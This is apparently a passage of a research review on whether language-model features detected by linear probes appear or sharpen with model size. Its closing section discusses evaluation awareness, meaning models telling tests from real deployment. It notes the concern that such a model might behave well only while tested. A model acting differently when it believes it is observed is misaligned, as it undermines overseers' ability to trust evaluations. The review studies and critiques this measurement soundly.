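| Pythia 6.9B | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 | 0.857 |
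| Pythia 12B | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.820 | 0.509 | 0.311 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.829 | 0.564 | 0.265 | 0.903 |

In the Pythia models, the gain over the baseline rises steadily with size, but only because the baseline falls. Accuracy is about the same in the first three models and lower in the largest. These results don't support Tamoyan and colleagues' interpretation that larger models have more robust self-awareness.

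The baseline falls because larger models recall more facts. Pythia 12B had 46 known facts for every 100 forgotten ones, so always answering "forgotten" would be right about 68% of the time, close to the baseline in the table. The 70-million-parameter model recalled so little that the same strategy would be right 82% of the time, which left the probe much less room to beat it. AUROC doesn't depend on how common each answer is, and it stays between 0.84 and 0.86 from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters.

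The real difference is between 70 million parameters, where the AUROC is close to chance, and 1.4 billion. Tamoyan and colleagues conclude that the signal needs a minimum model size, one of several claims of a sharp threshold in this literature. If they are right, the minimum lies between those two sizes, but they left out the three Pythia models in that range. It is also unclear what the probe could have found in the smallest model, because some of that model's "known" answers may just be common words that rank among its top 500 predictions after almost any prompt.

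Gemma 2 2B had a higher AUROC than Pythia 12B, despite having less than a quarter of the parameters, and almost the same AUROC as Gemma 2 9B. As with places and dates, the model family made a large difference. Gemma 2 2B was trained on nearly seven times as much text as the Pythia models and with distillation, and either difference could explain its higher score.

### Personality traits

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, trained linear probes to classify the 60 short statements in a standard questionnaire by the trait each describes. They compared a smaller and a larger model in each of three families: first-generation Gemma at 2 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 at 3 and 7 billion, and Llama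 3 at 3 and 8 billion.

Within each family, the two sizes gave very similar results. In all the main models, accuracy rose sharply at first, reached a high level about a fifth of the way through the layers and stayed there. Harada and Hamada contrast this with the results for places and dates. Their explanation is that recognising a trait depends on common words and evaluative language, which small models learn well, rather than on memorising particular facts.

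Sixty statements are too few to rule out a modest effect of size. Harada and Hamada tested each statement on a probe trained on the other 59, so each mistake changes the accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error would be about 5 points. The prompt may also have made the task easier for every model, because it listed the five traits to choose from. In the later layers, the probe could be detecting the answer the model was about to give.

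### Frequency, wording or reasoning steps?

Features for places, dates and perhaps truth get clearer as models grow, while those for personality traits, toxicity and parts of speech stay much the same. The signal for whether a model will recall a fact also stays much the same from 1.4 billion parameters upwards. The two groups differ in at least three ways that could explain the result.

One possible explanation is how often the relevant information comes up in training text, as the quantization model would predict. The place data fit this well. Gurnee and Tegmark limited their world places to those with well-read Wikipedia articles, and R² for these rose by 3% from Llama 2 7B to 70B. For the much more obscure places in New York City, it rose by 64%. But Gurnee and Tegmark didn't count how often each name appeared in the training text, so obscurity is only a rough stand-in for frequency.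 Frequency is a poor explanation for sentiment, because praise and complaint are common in ordinary text, yet the sentiment probe did 17 points worse on Llama 3.2 1B than on Gemma 2 2B.

Surface wording explains that result better. Palit and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break the activity of Gemma 2 2B into latents. Two first-layer latents that responded to slurs, expletives and insults about intelligence accounted for much of the toxicity score. Even a very small model can recognise such words. For sentiment, the most informative latent responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so the probe had to rely on something else. Palit and colleagues suggest that this involves combining information across a sentence, for instance to handle negation and metaphor. Personality statements and parts of speech fit the pattern too, because individual words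 give strong clues to both.

Truth cannot be read from individual words in the same way, and judging it may take several steps of computation. To evaluate "The city of Paris is not in France", a model has to recall where Paris is, compare that with the statement and then reverse the result. Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of Llama 2 13B, true and false statements about cities separated in the opposite direction from their negations, and the two directions aligned only in later layers. The number comparisons changed similarly between 13 and 70 billion parameters, as expected if larger models got further through the same computation.

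Most of the other evidence for this third explanation is weak. Places get slightly clearer with size by R², even though locating a famous city takes no obvious chain of steps. The reasoning probe did 11 points worse on the 1-billion-parameter model, but in Gemma it seems to partly detect the form of the question. For example, one informative latent responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual".

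Wording best explains why some features stay the same as models grow, and frequency best explains why some facts get clearer. Rare facts are also hard to guess from wording, so the two explanations overlap, and none of these studies varied either wording or frequency while holding the other fixed.

### Was anything missing at 2 to 3 billion parameters?

None of these studies shows that a concept is absent from a model with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark tested no models that small, and the probes in the other studies mostly succeeded at that size. Gurnee and colleagues found features with no dedicated neuron in smaller Pythia models, but a probe on the whole layer might still be able to read them.

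The two results that come closest to showing a missing feature are recall in Pythia 70M and truthfulness in Llama 3.2 1B, both smaller models. Even the Llama result is uncertain, because a score of 55.2% on about 2,000 test statements is further above guessing than chance would easily explain. The activations therefore probably carry some information about truth. Palit and colleagues also measured accuracy using only the 200 directions along which the activations varied most. If Llama 3.2 1B represents truth along a direction with little variation, their probe would have missed most of it.

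## Has anyone found a size below which a feature is missing?

Two studies report a minimum size. One puts it at about 400 million parameters for academic subjects such as physics and law, and the other near 10 billion for states such as perceived risk. Both found large differences between models, but the smaller models in each study may also have had the features.

### Academic subjects in Pythia

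In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) looked for features of academic subjects in ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran 26,074 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro through the models, each with its answer options, and kept the activations at the last token.

Sawmya and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on the activations of the 12-billion-parameter model. It had 512 latents, far fewer than the 5,120 dimensions of the model's residual stream, and only one latent could fire for each question. An autoencoder like this mostly sorts questions into groups. They chose these settings because the labels scored best with them. Only 211 of the 512 latents fired during training.

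Another language model wrote a label for each latent after reading the ten questions that activated it most. It then judged whether the label fitted ten more questions, five that activated the latent and five that didn't. Sawmya's team kept a latent if these judgements had an F1 above 0.9. With ten questions, only two scores pass: 1.00 for no errors and 0.91 for a single false alarm. A label that was right on 80% of questions would still pass about a quarter of the time.

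They then matched latents to nine subjects by how similar each latent's label was in meaning to the subject's name. The matching was loose enough that a latent labeled "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis" counted as chemistry. The three history latents were labeled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", none of which is specific to history.

The smaller models have narrower residual streams, from 128 dimensions at 14 million parameters to 4,096 at 6.9 billion, so this dictionary can't take their activations directly. To get round this, Sawmya and colleagues used orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that brings one set of points as close as possible to another. For each smaller model they looked for the matrix W that solves

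$$\min_{W}\ \lVert B - AW \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad WW^\top = I.$$

Each row of A holds the smaller model's activations for one question, and the same row of B holds the largest model's. ‖·‖_F² is the sum of all squared entries. W has one row for each dimension of the smaller model's residual stream and 5,120 columns. The condition WWᵀ = I lets W rotate or reflect the activations but not change their lengths, so the best W maximises the overlap tr(WᵀAᵀB). If UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of AᵀB, the solution is UVᵀ.

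Finally, Sawmya and colleagues ran the rotated activations through the dictionary and counted the labelled latents that fired. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, fewer than 5% fired. About 95% fired at 410 million parameters, and the share stayed above 98% from 2.8 billion upwards. For most subjects, the share jumped at the same point, which they interpret as the capacity a model needs to store such concepts.

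Business concepts are very unlikely to need more than 1 billion parameters, although the paper describes business as an exception that became stable only above that size. All six business latents were also on the economics list, where every latent was firing by 1 billion parameters. With so few latents, a single one shifted the business result by 17 percentage points.

### Missing or misaligned?

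The method that shows a sharp jump at 410 million parameters can also miss concepts that a model clearly has. Sawmya and colleagues counted subject latents in each of the 36 layers of Pythia 12B and found that most subjects were active in the first three layers, almost inactive in the middle layers, and active again in the last. The last layer works only with what earlier layers pass on, so the middle layers must have carried the information in a form that the dictionary couldn't detect.

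Something similar happened during training. Between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, the share of active latents in the 12-billion-parameter model fell by 32 percentage points, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya's team suggests, as one possible explanation, that the model was reorganising its features. That seems more likely than the model forgetting many subjects and then relearning them.

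A smaller model could seem to lack a feature for the same reason. To check the alignment, Sawmya and colleagues used the angle between activations to measure how similar each pair of questions was in a smaller model and in the largest one. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was only 0.34 for the 14-million-parameter model, but it rose sharply from 410 million parameters onwards and was above 0.95 from 2.8 billion. So the latents appeared at about the size where the models began to arrange the questions in a similar way to the largest model.

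A second measure, linear CKA, stayed above 0.90 at every size, but it mainly reflects the few directions with the most variation. Rotating activations doesn't change the angles or distances between them, so neither measure can show whether the rotation worked. The low correlation does mean that no rotation could have aligned the smallest models well with the largest. But a 160-million-parameter model might still separate physics from law well despite aligning poorly with the largest model.

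A probe trained on each model's own activations avoids the problem. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained difference-of-means probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 25 models, including nine Pythia sizes. They tested the probes on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. The probes succeeded on 13% of these contrasts in Pythia 14M and on at least 40% in every other model, including Pythia 70M and 160M. Grammar may be easier to learn than physics, but models under 200 million parameters can evidently represent at least one fairly abstract concept.

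Even if the jump at 410 million parameters is real, it can't explain why a feature would appear at 8 billion parameters but not at 3 billion, because both sizes are far above 410 million.

### Risk, effort and four other states

The other claimed threshold is much closer to that range. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) probed for six states of "functional metacognition", their term for internal variables that track a model's own situation. They say this doesn't imply consciousness. For each state they wrote 200 pairs of prompts, each pair asking one question in two ways, for instance as safety-critical or as having no stakes.

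They trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish the two framings, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the probe's test accuracy at each model's best layer. Guessing would score 0.50.

| State | Contrast between framings | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 235B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Scored answer or a friend's casual question | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
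| Self-assessed capability | Expert or small, error-prone model | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Perceived risk | Safety-critical or no stakes | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Computational effort | Answer only or full reasoning | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Audience expertise | PhD researcher or five-year-old | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Intentionality | Precise facts or open exploration | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
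| Mean | | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Li and colleagues describe a "phase transition" at about 10 billion parameters. They report that all six states are readable above that size, while below it some are partly readable and others remain at chance. But they tested no model between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, so the same scores would fit a sudden change at 1 billion or at 13 billion, or a steady rise with no transition. They also count a state as "readable" only if accuracy is at least 0.80, and a cut-off like that can make a steady rise look like a jump.

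### Total and active parameters

The parameter counts in this comparison don't all mean the same thing. Qwen3 30B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Scout are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers can have many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters that process a given token. Qwen3 30B, for example, has about 3 billion active parameters, which is what "A3B" means in its full name, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

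| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 billion | 14 billion | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 1.00 |

The steady rise disappears when the models are ordered by active parameters, because the model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token does better than the one that uses 14 billion.

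Whether total or active parameters matter more depends on the feature. Total parameters are probably the better guide to how many facts a model stores, since any expert can store them, while active parameters are a better guide to how much computation each token gets. All the experts in a layer read from and add to the same residual stream, so adding experts doesn't widen it. If recognising how a prompt is framed depends more on computation than on stored knowledge, the result for Qwen3 30B suggests that about 3 billion active parameters can be enough.

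### Recognising a state or recognising words?

Telling the prompts apart may take very little computation. Li and colleagues built each contrast from fixed opening phrases, so a simple search for words such as "safety-critical" could probably sort them. In Qwen3 30B, the probe for computational effort was already perfect after the first layer, and the probe for perceived risk reached 0.95. One layer lets the last token collect information from earlier words only once, which is enough to register that certain words occurred but hardly enough to assess a risk.

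*What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports a related result for concepts such as ambition in Llama 3 8B. Probes could detect a concept from token vectors that no layer had yet processed, provided the text was only a few sentences long. The wording explanation fits audience expertise less well. Accuracy for that concept in Qwen3 30B rose from 0.64 after the first layer to 0.99 at layer 31, so later layers must have contributed something.

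If the task is mostly about wording, the low scores at 0.6 billion parameters are puzzling, because the smallest model's answers clearly changed with some of the framings. Li and colleagues scored how direct the answers were, and the model averaged 2.68 when prompted for precise facts and 0.66 when prompted to explore. The activations must therefore have contained information about this contrast, which they call intentionality, yet the probe for it scored exactly 0.50.

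Li and colleagues also applied the same probes to other questions, from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual ones. The smallest model's intentionality probe was right 84% of the time there.

One possible explanation is how they split the prompts into training and test sets. They balanced the two labels but don't mention keeping pairs together. If one prompt from a pair was in the training set and the other was in the test set, the probe could have learned to associate their shared question with the wrong label for the test prompt. This can push accuracy below 50% when the signal from the framing is weak, and the intentionality scores at the ten layers they list for this model range from 0.39 to 0.48. New questions from SimpleQA would avoid the problem, so it could also explain why the probes for Qwen3 14B averaged 0.94 on SimpleQA but only 0.85 on the original test.

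The results for the smallest model may also contain a copying error. The accuracies for evaluation awareness and audience expertise are identical at all ten listed layers, which is very unlikely for two different sets of prompts.

Llama 4 Scout has a different problem. Its scores at every listed layer are close to multiples of one seventh (0.14, 0.29, 0.43 and so on). This suggests a test set of seven prompts, although Li and colleagues report 400 prompts per state, which should leave 80 for testing. The score of 0.43 for audience expertise, which they describe as below chance, would then mean three right answers out of seven. The perfect score for perceived risk, taken from the best of 48 layers, could easily be luck.

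Qwen3 235B's scores also fall in sevenths. Its perfect scores are more convincing, because four of the six states scored 1.00 at every listed layer after the first. But the gap between Llama and Qwen, which Li and colleagues attribute to architecture and training, may depend on a handful of prompts.

### Did the larger models use the states more?

Li and colleagues also steered the models with these directions. As a model answered maths questions, they added a probe's direction at a strength of +1 or −1. They then scored the answers on traits that the state should affect, such as brevity for computational effort. The effect of steering is the difference between the two scores,

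$$\Delta_s = s_{\alpha=+1} - s_{\alpha=-1},$$

and they count a state as steerable if the effect is at least 0.10 in either direction.

The table's first column of numbers gives their summary. The next two apply the same cut-off to their detailed results, with the first counting shifts in either direction and the second counting only shifts in the intended direction. The last column comes from a separate test on SimpleQA, in which they added all six directions at once and counted any shift in the intended direction, however small.

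| Model | Steerable states, summary | Steerable states, detailed results | Steerable in the intended direction | Intended shifts with all six added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If we count only effects that go the intended way, the smallest model has as many steerable states as the largest. The summary suggests that larger models have more, but it doesn't match the detailed results, and many of the effects go the wrong way. For example, adding the evaluation-awareness direction made Qwen3 14B's answers less formal instead of more formal.

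The larger models look better on the test with all six directions, but it used only 16 questions, and random shifts would produce three successes out of six on average. Qwen3 14B's three successes were all shifts of 0.08 or less. Li and colleagues argue that the six directions are independent because they are nearly perpendicular. This is weak evidence because random directions in a wide residual stream are also nearly perpendicular.

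The most striking single result also comes from a small sample. Steering Qwen3 14B towards higher self-assessed capability raised its accuracy from 25% to 44%, but on only 16 questions, so it got seven right instead of four. Steering Qwen3 30B towards brevity, also tested on only 16 questions, cut its average answer from 680 words to 491 with no loss of accuracy. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the same kind of steering cut answers from 290 words to 283 across 200 questions.

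### Studies with more models between 1 and 10 billion

To find a threshold between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a study has to test several models in or near that range. Li and Kim tested 14 models from five families, with between 1 and 10 billion parameters. They trained probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested the probes on contrasts such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". They counted a probe as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points.

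Success rates rose with size, up to 94% of contrasts in Qwen3 14B. In a further experiment, Li and Kim trained a probe on one contrast and tested it on another, and parameter count explained 59% of the variation between models. But the five models they selected for strong results all had 10 billion parameters or fewer, and included Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. In both Llama models, probes trained on English sentences worked almost as well on other languages as probes trained on those languages.

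These results show no sign of a feature that the 8-billion-parameter Llama has and the 3-billion-parameter one lacks. But the test was not very demanding. Average accuracy on English across the five selected models was only 67%, and Li and Kim probed only the last layer, which may not be the best one.

Planning comes closer to having a minimum model size in this range. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model has to represent "accountant" before writing it. The 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models always chose "a". The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better on cases that needed "an", but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

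In a second task, the model had to say how many animals were left after some had gone, which meant choosing between "is" and "are" before giving the number. When the correct verb was "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and the 8-billion-parameter model was perfect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that simple planning emerges between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

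They also examined the models' internals with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. Every transcoder had the same dictionary width, 163,840 latents, regardless of model size. Even models that did badly had latents for the planned word, such as one for accountancy. When the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models failed to write "an", multiplying the activation of these latents by five made "an" much more likely. When the models did write "an", setting these latents to zero made it less likely.

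The mid-range models therefore had the concept and could use it to choose the article, but often didn't activate it strongly enough at the right moment. Far fewer of the relevant latents were active when they failed than when they succeeded. In the two smallest models, these latents were seldom active at that point, but the models still had the knowledge. In the animal task, small models gave the right number even when the verb before it didn't match, as in "there are 1 dog".

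The size at which planning appeared also depended on the task and the training. On a Spanish version, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la", even the largest got no more than 60% of the "la" cases right. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base models, which had not gone through instruction tuning (training to follow requests). These did slightly better on "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, but were not reliable on "is" even at 14 billion.

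## Does recognising a test need a minimum model size?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or deployed for real use. Safety researchers worry about it because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. It is one of the six states that Li and colleagues reported as readable above about 10 billion parameters. Two other studies measured it across many model sizes, using nearly the same probe and the same test items. One found that it grows predictably with size, but the other found no common trend.

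### The shared probe

The method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The training data are 203 pairs of short exchanges. Both exchanges in a pair ask the same question, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and offer "yes" and "no" as options A and B. One exchange ends with the letter that means "this is a test" and the other with the opposite letter.

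At each layer ℓ, the researcher computes a difference-of-means direction v from the activations at the answer letter and scales it to length 1. The score of a new text x is the average reading along v over its T tokens:

$$v_\ell = \frac{\bar h_\ell^{\text{test}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{deploy}}}{\lVert \bar h_\ell^{\text{test}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{deploy}} \rVert}, \qquad s_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_\ell^\top h_{\ell,t}(x).$$

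The texts to be scored come from the Situational Awareness Dataset, Laine and colleagues' benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The relevant part has 400 short texts, half from tests and half from deployment. One asks for a lecture about a project-planning method. The probe therefore measures whether activations separate test-like texts from ordinary requests, not whether the model is thinking about its own situation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) similarly distinguishes the ability to recognise tests from the tendency to think about them.

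Researchers compute the probe's AUROC at each layer and report the highest. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the highest was 0.816, at layer 23 of 80. A random direction scored 0.517 and ranking the texts by length scored 0.584, so the probe detected more than length.

### A power law without Qwen

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) took this probe to models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They measured how far the best AUROC was from 0.5 and reported that this distance follows a power law in the parameter count N:

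$$|\text{AUROC} - 0.5| \propto N^{b}.$$

They drew a smoothed trend line but gave no value for b. The law can't hold indefinitely, because the distance can't exceed 0.5.

Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models but name only ten in the four families they analyse: five Gemma 3 models, two Phi-3, two Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS. The other five may be Qwen 2.5 models, which they tested and then left out because the results looked anomalous and other researchers had found that some benchmarks were in Qwen's training data. In the appendix, Qwen's scores do not rise with model size. The abstract of a forum version of the study lists Qwen and Llama as the families to be examined, so Qwen was probably part of the original plan.

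Excluding a family because it doesn't fit the trend makes the trend look more general than it is. Gemma 3 27B didn't fit the trend either, but it stayed in the analysis.

### Eleven models in three families

Manek (2026) tested more sizes per family in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. The table gives the best layer's AUROC and that layer's relative depth, from 0 at the start of the model to 1 at the end. The last column shows how often the model answered correctly when asked whether each text came from a test or from deployment.

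| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
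| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

As model size increases, Qwen's score rises, falls and then partly recovers, while Gemma 2's falls at every step. The highest score comes from a 1-billion-parameter model and is above the 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues reported for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the test items. Given the first 60% of a question, the Qwen models reproduced the rest no better than the Gemma and Llama models did. The items were also harder for all 11 models to predict than similar ones from the same benchmark, whereas memorisation would have made them easier. The models could still have been trained on text about AI testing in general, but these checks give no reason to exclude Qwen in particular.

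### How large does a difference have to be?

An AUROC from 400 texts is only an estimate. With m test texts and n deployment texts, its standard error at chance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}} = \sqrt{\frac{401}{480{,}000}} \approx 0.029.$$

The standard error shrinks as the AUROC rises, to about 0.024 at 0.75. The difference between two models' AUROCs combines both errors, so its standard error is typically about 0.035. The next table applies a common approximation to Manek's results.

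| Comparison | Change in AUROC | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 3B | +0.081 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B to 7B | −0.102 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B to 14B | +0.064 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | −0.096 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9B to 27B | −0.074 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | −0.170 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B to 3B | −0.179 | 5.6 |

By the usual standard of two standard errors, Qwen's drop at 7 billion parameters is probably real, but its recovery at 14 billion could be noise. The overall fall in Gemma 2 and the drop in Llama are much too large to be sampling noise. This calculation treats the errors of two models as independent. Since all the models read the same texts, their errors are probably positively correlated, which would make the true uncertainty somewhat smaller. But the calculation also leaves out any uncertainty from the choice of training pairs and layer.

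### Why the two studies disagree

The two main analyses overlap only on Qwen 2.5. Chaudhary and colleagues also studied Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, while Manek also studied Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. In Qwen 2.5, neither study found that scores rose steadily with model size, and both found that the 32-billion-parameter model scored highest near its second layer. The dispute is therefore about whether a trend in some model families holds for all of them.

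The two studies also scored layers differently. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how far a layer's AUROC was from chance (0.5), so they would treat 0.2 the same as 0.8. Manek took the highest AUROC and would ignore a layer at 0.2. There is a case for counting both directions, because the probe is trained on answer letters but applied to whole texts, and Manek warns that the sign of the score has no fixed meaning. Gemma 2 27B, listed at 0.586, might have a layer far below 0.5 that the table doesn't show. But counting both directions also makes it easier for a layer to score well by luck.

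Both studies chose the best layer using the same 400 texts on which they reported its score. This inflates the scores, especially for deeper models, which have more layers to choose from. If every layer independently scored at chance, the best of 16 would score about 0.55 on average and the best of 64 about 0.57, so sampling noise alone adds little to the trend.

The real effect could be larger, because layers differ by more than sampling noise. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of probe on about 35 open models. Averaged over all layers, most models scored close to 0.5, while their best layers scored between 0.60 and 0.86. If layer scores varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 16 independent layers would average 0.68 and the best of 64 would average 0.73, with no change in the feature. Neighbouring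 layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect, but it could still account for part of an upward trend.

The bias from choosing and scoring the layer on the same texts can't explain the fall in Gemma 2, whose larger models have more layers but score lower. Choosing the layer on half the texts and scoring it on the other half would remove this bias.

### The best layer moves

Manek's main finding is that the signal is strongest at earlier layers in larger Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer is near the end of the model at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, in the middle at 7 billion, and at the very beginning at 14 and 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it moves from late layers at 2 and 9 billion to about a third of the way through at 27 billion. In both Llama models, it is in the middle. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models represent the context of a prompt more abstractly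 and make it available at earlier layers.

The Qwen result at 14 billion parameters has a simpler explanation. The model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is layer 1, and Manek recorded the residual stream before each layer's attention. No layer has processed the text at that point, so each token's vector depends only on the token itself. The probe's direction comes from the answer letters, so here it can only be the difference between the vectors for "A" and "B". The two letters can't cancel exactly because 203 is odd. That direction contains nothing about tests, yet it separated the texts with an AUROC of 0.754. Even if the layer numbering is off by one, only one layer has run.

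If a direction between two letters can score this well, similar scores elsewhere in the table are weak evidence of evaluation awareness. They may instead come from differences in the texts' vocabulary or layout that many directions capture.

The best layer also varies between setups. Nayan and colleagues found it at layer 4 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, whereas Manek found it at layer 41 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Nayan and colleagues also tested Qwen3 14B with its reasoning mode on and off, which changes the prompt but not the parameters. The best layer moved from 6 to 33, while the AUROC hardly changed, at 0.696 and 0.684. When several layers score almost equally well, small changes in the setup can change which one ranks first.

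### Asking the model directly

In most of the models Manek tested, the probe did better than the model's own answers. The probe was scored by AUROC and the answers by accuracy, so comparing them requires a conversion. If the scores for both kinds of text follow bell curves of equal width, the probe's AUROC of 0.79 on Qwen 2.5 3B corresponds to about 72% accuracy at the best cut-off. The model got 47.5% when asked, so the different scales don't explain the gap. For Gemma 2 9B, the same conversion gives about 61%, which matches the accuracy of its answers.

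Gemma 2 2B answered correctly 77% of the time, while its probe's AUROC of 0.756 corresponds to about 69% accuracy, so the model's activations must contain information that this probe misses. The Llama 3.2 1B result is weaker evidence about the model's ability, because only 60% of its answers were in a usable form and Manek left out the rest.

Larger models do better when the texts are whole conversations. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to judge 500 transcripts. Those with up to 2 billion parameters were close to chance, and the best, Qwen3 14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714. On average, a tenfold increase in size raised AUROC by only about 0.07, which works out to 0.03 for an increase from 3 to 8 billion parameters. Within a model family, instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17. How well a model answered was not clearly related to how well the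 probe worked on it.

### Testing the disagreement again

The later results partly support both sides. Nayan's team found that scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models rose from 0.680 at 1 billion parameters to 0.755 at 4 billion and 0.810 at 12 billion. This gives Chaudhary and colleagues some support, as the original study also used instruction-tuned models. The base versions of Gemma 3 showed no such rise.

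Nayan and colleagues also reproduced Manek's Llama results almost exactly. For the instruction-tuned models, they found 0.860 at 1 billion parameters and 0.696 at 3 billion, with the same best layers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.718, so an 8-billion-parameter model again did worse than one an eighth of its size. That is hard to reconcile with a law that holds across families. Manek's narrower claim that the trend depends on the family fits all of these results better.

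Even the rise in Gemma 3 may have more to do with format than with testing. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary requests. The probe classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in benchmark format, but none of the conversational test items. A probe trained on all four combinations of format and purpose classified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests, and 100% of the conversational test items. However, those test items all came from one dataset, so the second probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

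Nayan and colleagues then scored their Gemma models on Devbunova's texts, again at the best layer:

| Instruction-tuned model | Situational Awareness Dataset | Texts that vary format and purpose separately |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.687 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.707 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.680 | 0.745 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.755 | 0.673 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.810 | 0.728 |

The steady rise in Gemma 3 disappears, and the smallest model now scores highest. In Gemma 2, the larger model does better on both sets of texts, the reverse of what Manek found. These reversals suggest that the choice of texts matters at least as much as model size.

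The choice of probe matters even more. On Gemma 2 9B, Nayan and colleagues compared a difference-of-means probe with a logistic-regression probe trained on texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The difference-of-means probe stayed near chance, while the logistic-regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 on texts it had not seen. The logistic-regression probe may well have relied on format, but the model's activations clearly contained information that separates the two kinds of text. A low probe score on a larger Gemma model therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost the distinction.

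Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their probe for *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a real user or an evaluator. They tested it on other texts in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, and the probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six. In the Olmo 3 models, the signal was present before instruction tuning and got stronger with it.

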